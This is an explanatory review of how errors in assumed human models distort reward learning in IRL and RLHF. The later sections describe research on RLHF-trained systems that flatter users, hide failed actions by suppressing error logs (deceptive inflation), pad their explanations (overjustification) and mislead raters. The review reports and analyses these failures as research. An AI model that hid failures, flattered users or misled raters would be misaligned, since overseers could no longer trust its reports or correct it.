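A person who chooses A over B about half the time could still lose a lot by getting the wrong one. They may value the two almost equally, in which case the loss is small, but they may instead have a strong preference and a very low β. Designers can't solve the problem by ignoring reward functions with tiny numbers, because potential shaping can add the same large numbers to two such functions with opposite rankings, making both big without changing either ranking.

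The second kind is an error in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed factor differs at all from the one the person uses, the STARC distance cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. They explain why with an environment of three places, where a person can go from the first to the last either directly or through the middle one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight home is worth 1 to Tom, while stopping at a lender's office brings him 182 at once and costs him 200 one step later. If the right discount factor for judging his interests is 0.91, the stop is worth 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0, so he should go straight home. But Tom is slightly short-sighted and acts as if the factor were 0.90. The stop seems to him to be worth 182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2, and at β = 1 he makes it 73% of the time. A method that assumes a factor of 0.91 will infer that stopping is better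 for him.

That conclusion would be right for Ann, who gets 2 from the stop and loses nothing later. She uses the same discount factor as Tom, so the stop seems worth 2 to her as well, and she behaves exactly as he does. Their reward functions differ only by potential shaping at a discount factor of 0.90, but at 0.91 they rank the two routes in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. Any reward function the method infers from this behaviour must therefore be at least 0.5 away from Tom's or from Ann's.

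A more accurate discount factor doesn't remove the problem, but the rewards have to be more extreme to cause it. If the method assumed 0.901 instead of 0.91, Tom would have to receive 1,802 and repay 2,000 to produce the same result. Designers are unlikely to get the factor exactly right. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, and they note in their earlier paper that researchers usually choose the factor somewhat arbitrarily.

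The third kind of error is in the transition function. Skalse and Abate imagine a walker on a grid whose opposite edges join, so walking off one side leads back onto the other. Every step on firm ground goes where the walker intends, but on slippery ground a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. The other directions work the same way.

One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. A second gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On slippery ground the two are equivalent, because a step to the right earns an average of (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 under the second function too. On firm ground they are opposites, since the first rewards walking right and the second rewards walking left. A walker who wrongly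 believes that the ground is slippery will head right in either case. A method that correctly models the ground as firm, and assumes the walker knows it is firm, will infer that the walker prefers going right, which is the opposite of the truth if the walker has the second function. Similar pairs of reward functions exist whenever the real and assumed probabilities differ, even if they differ for only one action in one state.

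### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Tom's visit to the lender shows how both papers can be right. Suppose the method is given that he will repay 200 and only has to infer how much he receives. It would infer 184 instead of 182. Measured by the size of the numbers, as Hong and colleagues do, this is an error of about 1%. The STARC distance is 1, the largest possible, because the method ranks the two routes in the wrong order. The order is what matters when a system has to choose Tom's route. But the wrong route leaves him only one unit worse off. The STARC distance is still at its maximum because that one unit is the whole difference between the two routes.

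The papers also treat ambiguity differently. If the method has to infer both sums, it can't settle on one answer, because receiving 184 and repaying 200 fits Tom's behaviour perfectly, but so does receiving 2 and repaying nothing. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also criticise strong log-concavity as an obscure condition and say that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds.

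Hong and colleagues also bound the expected error over the data that a given person produces, whereas Skalse and Abate consider the worst case, where a single badly inferred reward function is enough to make a method fail. Few decisions are as finely balanced as Tom's. If he received 5 and repaid 4, the same error in the discount factor would change the value of the stop by only 0.04. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ranking. Their later theorems show that this is not guaranteed, but it may still be true for most of the reward functions that people have.

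Finally, a small error in a parameter can cause a large error in predicted behaviour. Tom, whose discount factor is 0.90, stops at the lender 73% of the time, but with a factor of 0.91 he would stop only 27% of the time. The KL divergence between these two behaviours is about 0.46, which is large enough that the bound in Hong and colleagues would guarantee very little. Their constants for short-sightedness and false beliefs are so large because they have to cover people like Tom.

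Designers could avoid some of the worst cases by allowing only plausible reward functions. For example, Skalse and Abate observe that if only one transition carries reward, the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal, so an error in it does no harm. Ruling out huge rewards that almost cancel would also exclude Tom's case. But such a restriction is another assumption about what people want, and it backfires if it excludes the true reward function. Tom's situation is realistic, since many loans offer a large sum now for a slightly larger one later.

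Whether the average-case or the worst-case result is the better guide depends on what the reward function is for. If a system will make the same sort of decisions as the person it observed, the average case is probably more relevant, and the experiments suggest that better human models will help. The worst case matters more if the system will search through many policies or work in places the person never visited. Hong and colleagues accept part of this argument. They measure errors in θ rather than the performance of a system that uses it, because some environments would amplify even a small disagreement between the learned and true reward functions. Skalse and Abate show that even when the human model is perfect, none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies in an environment with a different transition function.

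### Is an error in β really harmless?

In both papers, Skalse and Abate find only one kind of error harmless, a wrong value for the rationality parameter β. Their result assumes that the method has access to the person's exact policy. When the method has only a few observations, β also determines how much each one changes its estimate. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better option, the better one is worth one unit more, and the person picks B once. The odds that B is better are then about 2.7 to 1 if the method assumes β = 1, and about 148 to 1 if it assumes β = 5. If the person's real β is 1 and they picked B by mistake, a method that assumes 5 will give the wrong answer a probability of about 99%.

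Experiments with simulated people support this. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) present QVIRL, a method that infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. They simulated people in gridworlds at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal. For each level, they ran QVIRL with β, the rationality it assumes, set to each of the four levels in turn. They used 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. They then compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action.

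With little data, QVIRL worked best when β, which sets how rational it assumes people are, was below its true value. Overall, a slight underestimate of β did less harm than an overestimate. An underestimate makes the method more cautious, which is useful when each demonstration carries a lot of weight. QVIRL also starts with an expectation of how large rewards are likely to be, so it can't fully make up for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, at least until the data outweigh that expectation.

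The theorem concerns the ranking of policies after unlimited observation, so the experiment doesn't contradict it. Bajgar and colleagues also measured the probability given to the best action rather than the error in the reward function, so a learner with a perfect ranking could still score badly by acting too randomly or too consistently. But real systems always have limited data, so the experiment is the more useful guide for them.

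An error in β can also matter when the size of the rewards affects what a system does. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study systems that choose the environments in which people demonstrate a task, so that the inferred reward function will work in new environments. Both the people and the system in their model act with some randomness, and larger rewards make their choices more consistent. A system that gets the scale of the rewards wrong will therefore act too randomly or not randomly enough, even if its ranking is perfect. Villin and colleagues report that if the method assumes the wrong level of randomness, their guarantees still hold, but with an extra error proportional to how far the person falls short of optimal behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues suggest estimating β from the demonstrations along with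 the rewards, which would at least spare designers from guessing it.

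## What happens when people's comparisons do not follow the assumed choice rule?

RLHF models every comparison as depending on the difference between two scores, and it fits the same scores to all raters. Real comparisons violate these assumptions. Raters respond to length and flattery as well as quality, they disagree with one another, and their preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. When they compare clips of behaviour, they may be judging something other than total reward.

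### Length, style and agreement

Raters tend to prefer longer answers, but only slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the chosen answers in a set of human comparisons were a little longer on average than the rejected ones, although length alone did little to distinguish them. *Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, found that people tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

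A reward model, the program that RLHF fits to people's comparisons, can favour some features of an answer more strongly than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of answers, with three judgements per pair, and four reward models scored the same kind of pairs.

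People were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated version, with an average correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices. For the reward models the correlation was +0.36, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 39.4% of pairs. The training data seem to explain part of this difference. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. Answers with lists may also have been better organised, so the raters weren't necessarily wrong to prefer them. But a model trained only on which answer won can't easily separate the effect of the list from that of the content.

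How much people like agreement may depend on whether the system is agreeing with their own view. Raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues read replies to someone else's opinion and chose the sycophantic version about half the time. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants judged replies in live or hypothetical conversations. They rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, and rated their likelihood of using the system again 13% higher. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports an average respect rating of 3.66 for an objective AI, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one.

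Raters don't always prefer stronger flattery, however. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies to personal and workplace conflicts, ranging from critical to extremely flattering. As with length, ratings rose at first, from critical to neutral or supportive replies, then fell when the replies became sycophantic. If the training data contain mostly moderate cases, a reward model may learn only that more flattery is better, and a system trained on it could flatter users far more than raters like.

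The evidence about assertiveness is less direct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) concerns how much people rely on confident answers, which is related to, but not the same as, preferring them in a comparison.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how a bias in raters' choices becomes a habit in the trained system. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the system can either agree or correct it. If raters lean towards agreement, the reward model will tend to give agreeing replies higher scores, and training will make those replies more common. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies have one score and all corrections have another,

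odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(k × score gap)

where k is the strength of training. A larger k lets the system move further from its original behaviour in pursuit of a high score.

For example, raters who prefer agreement 62% of the time produce a score gap of 0.5. With that same bias, a system that originally agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time will do so 29% of the time at k = 1, 75% at k = 5 and 97% at k = 10. A system that never agreed with false beliefs would still never do so, because the formula multiplies the original odds, which are zero.

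This effect depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning, so agreement can win a majority in most pairings without producing it. The log-odds for a pairing are log(chance of winning / chance of losing), which is the score gap at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts that pairing's win rate. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. The average log-odds is then about −0.09, so the reward function favours correction slightly. This assumes that the Bradley-Terry model can fit all the win rates. If it can't, Shapira and colleagues show that the bias has to exceed the model's error by a certain margin before it is sure to tilt the scores.

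To see how often reward models favour agreement, researchers used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an unfounded objection. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a system write several replies to each question and keep the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

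The experiment tests how a biased reward function changes behaviour, but not whether raters caused the bias. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies. That would fit the contrast between studies where people judged replies to strangers and studies where they judged replies to themselves, although those studies also differed in many other ways.

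### Correcting one bias at a time

One obvious remedy is to subtract points for the feature that raters or reward models overvalue. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a system more sycophantic. In the simple case above, this penalty equals the score gap of 0.5. Applying it requires a program that detects agreement reliably, and a system under training may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

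Penalising one feature of a model's answers can also shift the training pressure to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without a penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

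Developers could easily miss that a correction has moved a bias elsewhere instead of removing it. They usually estimate a bias on a fixed set of answers, correct it, and test the corrected reward model on answers of the same kind. The trained system then writes different answers, and the reward model may rely on different features to score them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that evaluators cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias by using any score computed only on the fixed set, even if they know the true reward of every answer. They examined 30 published corrections and found that none reported the evidence needed to make this distinction. They advise training systems on the corrected reward model and measuring how several features change.

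Corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some recent reward models penalise long answers. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on comparisons that the exaggerated answer lost, the models' average disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but their disagreement about sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

### Preferences that go in a circle

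Even a rater who ignores length and flattery might not have preferences that fit a single score. Raheja and Pochhi attribute cycles to different features dominating different comparisons. Imagine three answers:

| Answer | Errors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 200 |
| C | 1 | 300 |

A rater might pick the shorter of two answers when they differ by one error, but the one with fewer errors when they differ by two. She could then prefer answer A to B and B to C because each is shorter, but C to A because C has two fewer errors. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, list such cycles among the ways the Bradley-Terry model can be misspecified.

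The program will still return scores. For example, a rater might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, as if the rater had no preferences. If the data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, the program fits them perfectly but predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time, when the true rate is 30%.

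A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Giving each answer a single score cannot represent this cycle, so some methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, work with the pairwise preferences directly instead of fitting a score.

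### Many raters treated as one

Disagreement between people causes trouble even when there is no cycle. RLHF normally fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons, which treats differences between people as noise around a shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this amounts to holding an election under the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn rival. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda scores. The mathematics is old, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied it to RLHF.

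Suppose five raters rank three answers from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Each rater always chooses the answer they ranked higher, and each pair appears equally often in the data.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

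Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, yet B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, but B actually wins 40% of the time. This happens because the program adjusts the scores until each answer's average predicted win rate matches its actual average. B's predicted win rates are 58% against A and 82% against C, which average 70%, the same as its actual average. Raising an answer's score always raises its average predicted win rate, so the answer with the highest average must have the highest score.

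If we drop C from the data, A wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and ends up 0.41 ahead of B, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. A also comes out ahead if we keep C but compare A with B more than twice as often as we compare either with C. When the Bradley-Terry model is false, the fitted scores depend partly on which comparisons we collect and how often. If the model were true, any set of comparisons would give the same score differences, given enough data.

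Developers can also change the voting rule by accident. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward function. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. In this example, A wins both of its contests, so it would come first.

B may be the right winner, since it is nobody's last choice, while two raters like A least. The Borda count tends to favour such compromises over answers that divide people, and critics say it therefore rewards blandness. Either winner is defensible, but a developer who thinks RLHF measures a shared opinion won't notice the need to choose between them.

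### What near-copies do to the scores

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, which makes this dependence on the data harder to avoid. In the example, suppose the developers add three paraphrases of B, and every rater is indifferent between the four versions. Each version of B now wins 40% of the time against A, 50% against each of the other three and 100% against C, for an average of 58%. A still wins 60% of the time against every rival, so adding the paraphrases moves A ahead of B into first place.

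In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of an answer gives the copy almost the same score as the original and barely changes the existing answers' scores. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward function doesn't meet this condition, even when the data match the population's true win rates exactly.

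Their solution weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies share a region, so each counts for less. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted method is robust to approximate clones, provided that raters' rewards change smoothly as answers change. In the example, B would return to first place if its four versions together had the weight that B had alone.

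Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the result using a language model to write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of rater with different interests in food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average score at first, but art overtook it when they added near-copies. With the weighted method, the scores hardly changed. The example shows that near-copies can change the outcome, but the researchers constructed it for that purpose and don't claim to know how often this happens in practice.

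The weights also depend on how developers measure the distance between answers. Two replies that differ only by the word "not" may have nearly the same text but opposite meanings. Weighting also doesn't determine whether C should have been in the data. C isn't a copy of A or B, so including it can still change which of them wins.

### What win rates cannot show

Comparisons are a poor measure of how much people care. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a rater who values A ten units above B picks A 99.995% of the time, and a rater who values A a hundred units above B picks it only slightly more often. Suppose three raters value A ten units above B and two value B ten units above A. A wins about 60% of comparisons and is worth two units more on average. If the two who prefer B instead value it a hundred units above A, A still wins about 60% of comparisons, but B is worth 34 units more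 on average.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that, even with two raters, two answers and unlimited data, any method can be arbitrarily far from the average of the raters' true rewards. This failure differs from the one with A, B and C, where the Borda count did not follow the majority, because here following the majority may not maximise the average reward.

Researchers measure the possible loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the chosen answer. They take the worst case among all populations that would give the same win rates. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues for rewards between 0 and 1. If a system always gives the Borda winner, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the rationality parameter β and at most in proportion to β². When each rater makes only one comparison, no method can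 guarantee a distortion much below β/2. The guarantee gets worse as β rises and raters become more consistent, because a slight preference then produces almost the same choices as a strong one.

With only one comparison per rater, a population that is indifferent between A and B also looks the same as one split evenly between people who strongly prefer A and people who strongly prefer B. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per rater can reveal the mix of opinions, but only under additional assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

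The results so far assume that each answer has its own score, but a real reward model calculates all its scores from one set of parameters. As a result, it can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every rater agrees on which is better, which the Borda count never does. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues in which this happens to a reward model that adds up weighted features, because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons favour the answer that nobody prefers. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes a separate problem with direct preference optimisation. The system being trained may be unable to represent the true reward function, so it can learn the wrong ranking even from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

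### Summed reward or regret?

When people compare clips of behaviour, the usual formula assumes that they add up the reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done. When the outcome of every action is certain and there is no discounting,

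regret = best possible return from the start − (reward in the clip + best possible return from the end)

Suppose a car is three steps from a goal worth 10, and each step costs 1, so the best possible return is 7. In one clip the car drives two steps towards the goal, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula, which compares total rewards, predicts that people will be evenly divided. But after the first clip the car can still collect 9, so the regret is 7 − (−2 + 9) = 0. After the second it can collect only 5, so the regret is 4. If people judge by regret and β = 1, they will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more realistic than an even split.

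Knox and colleagues tested whether summed reward or regret better predicted the choices of people comparing clips from a delivery game with a known reward function. Regret did, and the reward functions inferred with it led to better play. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret can identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes can't. However, a program using regret has to calculate the best possible return under every reward function it considers.

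If people judge by regret but the program assumes summed reward, it will learn how good each action is compared with the best one and treat that as the reward. In the example, it could give 0 to a step towards the goal and −2 to a step away. A system that always took the highest-scoring action would then drive straight to the goal. But the program could equally well give these steps 2 and 0, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change its predictions about clips of equal length. A system that maximised the total of those scores would drive back and forth forever, because it would stop earning points once it reached the goal. In later work, Knox and colleagues found that using the wrong assumption does little harm if designers guard against a pitfall of this kind.

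The distinction disappears when raters compare two complete answers to the same question and nothing follows. Both answers have the same starting point, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. In a longer conversation, regret and reward can favour different responses. For example, a clarifying question may have no value in itself but still be the best next step. If a rater chooses it for that reason, the program could wrongly learn that people value being asked questions.

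## What happens when people know less than the method assumes?

RLHF treats a rater's choice as a judgement of what a system did, but raters can only judge the part they see and understand. A coding assistant, for example, might run hundreds of commands in the background and show its user a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses what standard RLHF learns from people who see only part of what a system did.

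The analysis changes one thing in the Bradley-Terry model. The system knows the whole trajectory, while the rater sees only part of it, such as the log, and forms a belief about the rest. A belief here is a probability for each trajectory that might have taken place, given what the rater saw. The rater then compares expected returns under this belief:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β × (expected return of A, given what the rater saw − expected return of B, given what the rater saw))

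The rater's belief can be any set of probabilities, so the rater may be gullible or paranoid. The model overestimates people in other ways, because it assumes that they average correctly over everything that might have happened. The researchers expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those in the model.

Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything that happened in each trajectory. It infers differences in return from win rates, so it credits each trajectory with the return the rater believed it had. If a given trajectory always looks the same to the rater, the method learns this apparent return exactly, apart from a constant, given unlimited comparisons. Training then selects the policy that looks best to the rater.

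If a rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, apparent and true returns would agree on average. For example, a rater who knew how often the system hides its errors could mark down every log that shows no errors by the right amount. But training keeps changing how the system behaves, so beliefs that were once correct may be out of date.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

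A rater overestimates a trajectory if its apparent return is higher than its true return, and underestimates it if the apparent return is lower. Averaging these errors over everything a policy does gives its overestimation error and its underestimation error. The researchers use them to define two ways in which one policy can go wrong compared with another, such as the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better, and raters overestimate it more.
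- Overjustification: the policy is worse, and raters underestimate it less.

Overjustification leaves raters better informed, but it can take time away from more useful work. The researchers give the example of a PhD student who has an hour a week with a supervisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan, but instead spends the whole hour explaining. The supervisor learns more about what the student did, but the student gets no advice.

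The main theorem concerns a policy that looks best to raters but isn't the best, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

apparent return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error

The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. That gap equals how much people overestimate the policy minus how much they underestimate it. Compared with the best policy, people must therefore overestimate the selected policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

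A system can be "deceptive" in this sense without intending to deceive or representing what raters believe. Training only has to reward behaviour that raters overrate. The same result covers direct preference optimisation. But the theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, so it doesn't show how often these failures occur or how serious they are.

RLHF can also select a policy that looks worse than it is. If the best policy looks identical to a disastrous one, and raters therefore underrate it heavily, RLHF may select a mediocre policy that they underrate by less.

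### How suspicious does a rater need to be?

In one of the researchers' examples, an assistant is installing software. It has already installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user, and can either stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10, for a total of 11, and failure subtracts 5, for a total of −4.

The assistant can also suppress error messages. A success still appears in the log but a failure does not, so after a failure the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the driver. A hidden failure leaves the user worse off by an additional r.

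Let h be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log shows the driver and nothing else. To the rater, such a log is worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h × (5 + r)

A failure in plain view is worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the assistant learns to hide errors unless the rater is at least 83% sure that a log showing no errors omits a failure. This threshold falls to 50% if r is 5 and 10% if r is 45, because when raters mind concealment more, a weaker suspicion is enough to deter it.

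However, suspicion can cause a different mistake. The table compares the assistant's three options in two situations, with r = 1.

| Option | True return, 50% chance of success | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
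| Try CUDA, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If an attempt to install CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the assistant should try it and show any errors. RLHF instead trains it to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. If the chance is only 10%, the assistant should stop without trying. But the resulting log looks the same as one with a hidden failure, so a suspicious rater distrusts it. The assistant therefore learns to make a visible attempt that will probably fail, which is called overjustification, so that it doesn't appear to have hidden a failure.

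When CUDA isn't worth trying, no level of suspicion in the rater leads to the right policy, which is to stop. Stopping always produces the doubtful log, while trying with errors hidden produces either the same log or a visible success, so trying always looks better. Raters who are easily satisfied get hidden failures, and other raters get open ones.

The second example has the same structure, except that a successful installation is normally silent. The assistant can prove that it succeeded by printing a long log, which the user would rather not read. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success and the long log carries a penalty of 1. A rater who thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success then teaches the assistant to skip the installation, because the rater gives it credit for the silence. A less trusting rater teaches it to print the long log. Neither rater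 teaches it to install the package quietly, which is what the user wants. Systems trained with simulated raters across a range of beliefs and penalties switched behaviour at the calculated point in the first example, and in all but four cases in the second.

A clever rater might try to compensate by choosing differently, but this can't always work. For example, a good outcome and a poor one may look the same to the rater, while attempts at the good one occasionally end in a third outcome that the rater can tell apart. If the rater favours the shared appearance, the system pursues the poor outcome, because it produces that appearance every time. If the rater favours the third outcome, the system pursues that instead, so no pattern of choices makes standard RLHF aim for the good one.

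### What a correct model of the rater can recover

Correcting the human model is only a partial remedy. Even if the method uses the right formula and an exact account of what the rater would believe after seeing each log, the rater's choices identify only an average return for the trajectories that could have produced that log. The average is weighted by how likely the rater thinks each trajectory is, and the choices don't show how the returns of those trajectories differ.

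In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values success at 11 in both. A rater who valued success at −89 without suppression and 111 with it would have the same average, and would make the same choices in every comparison. A method that inferred this second set of values would teach the assistant to suppress errors, even though its model of the rater was perfect.

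*When Your AIs Deceive You* uses the term "ambiguity" for the set of such undetectable changes to the return function. A change belongs to this set if some reward function could produce it and if, under the rater's beliefs, it averages to zero for everything the rater might see. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to a constant and this ambiguity. The ambiguity can change which policy is best, unlike potential shaping, which also leaves rewards undetermined. The researchers found a case where a return function that fit the data perfectly led to a worse policy than standard RLHF did.

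Sometimes there is no ambiguity even though the rater can't tell two trajectories apart. In the example with long logs, the rater confuses a silent success with stopping early. But the return is a sum of rewards for states, and every state the assistant passes through when it stops early also occurs in trajectories the rater can identify. The other comparisons therefore determine the return of stopping early, and the average of the two returns then gives the return of the silent success.

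In practice nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. If the correct model would leave no ambiguity, and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, then

error in the return function ≤ ρ × size of the true return function × constant

where ρ is the size of the error in the beliefs. The constant grows as the situation comes closer to being ambiguous. This also limits the damage to behaviour. If every trajectory's inferred return is within 1 of the truth, the policy that the method selects can be at most 2 units worse than the best. The result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's worst cases, but it relies on favourable conditions. Only one return function fits the data, as Hong and colleagues also assumed, and the method is right about everything except the beliefs.

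The researchers used a simulated rater to test the idea in two situations from each example. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. The method that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three of the four cases, but in the fourth, the policy it chose still hid errors because of the ambiguity. One of the three successes also came from the CUDA example, where the ambiguity remains, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. The corrected method was given the simulated rater's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, so the test shows that a correct model of the rater can help, but not how to get one.

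### Modelling what raters think they saw

Real raters don't assign probabilities to thousands of possible command histories. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. The features a rater believes a trajectory has may differ from the ones it actually has. The trajectory's return is the sum of its features' values, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present.

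In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it positive feedback. A method that accounted for this mistaken belief could credit the feedback to grasping, which is what the evaluators wanted.

One of their examples concerns code, illustrated here with invented numbers. A rater gives 3 points to a program that works and seems safe but has a security hole. If the rater never notices a hole in any program, the ratings are consistent with any value for holes, so a method could assign holes a positive value. But if the rater notices a hole in a second working program and rates it −2, a method that is given what the rater noticed can infer that working code is worth 3 and a hole −5, so the first program should also have scored −2. Standard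 RLHF would treat the two ratings as conflicting judgments of programs with the same features.

Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the return function if every combination of features that really occurs is a weighted sum of combinations that raters believe they see. Raters can make many mistakes and still meet this condition, but they must notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. If no rater can spot a certain type of security hole, more ratings won't help.

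The method also requires researchers to know which features matter and when raters miss them, and they can't infer this from the ratings alone. A model with "goodness" as its only feature would fit any feedback, but to use it, researchers would already have to know how good every trajectory was. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of return function and feedback that the true model allows, and still leaves no ambiguity. These requirements conflict because a more flexible model tends to leave more return functions consistent with the same feedback.

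They suggest building such a model from a large AI model, using its internal activity as the list of features. One copy processes what the rater saw, and a simple formula is fitted to predict the rater's scores from that copy's internal activity. A second copy processes what really happened, and the same formula, applied to its activity, gives the return.

This works only if the first copy misses whatever the rater missed, which is easy to arrange if the information was absent from what the rater saw. In that case, the proposal amounts to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model trains on the rater's partial view instead of the full trajectory.

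The problem is much harder if the rater had the information but didn't understand it. Lang and Forré propose prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe this as speculative and did not test it. An AI model told to imitate a person may still internally represent what that person would miss, and a weaker model may miss different things than people do.

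### Evidence from trained language models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. Raters had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

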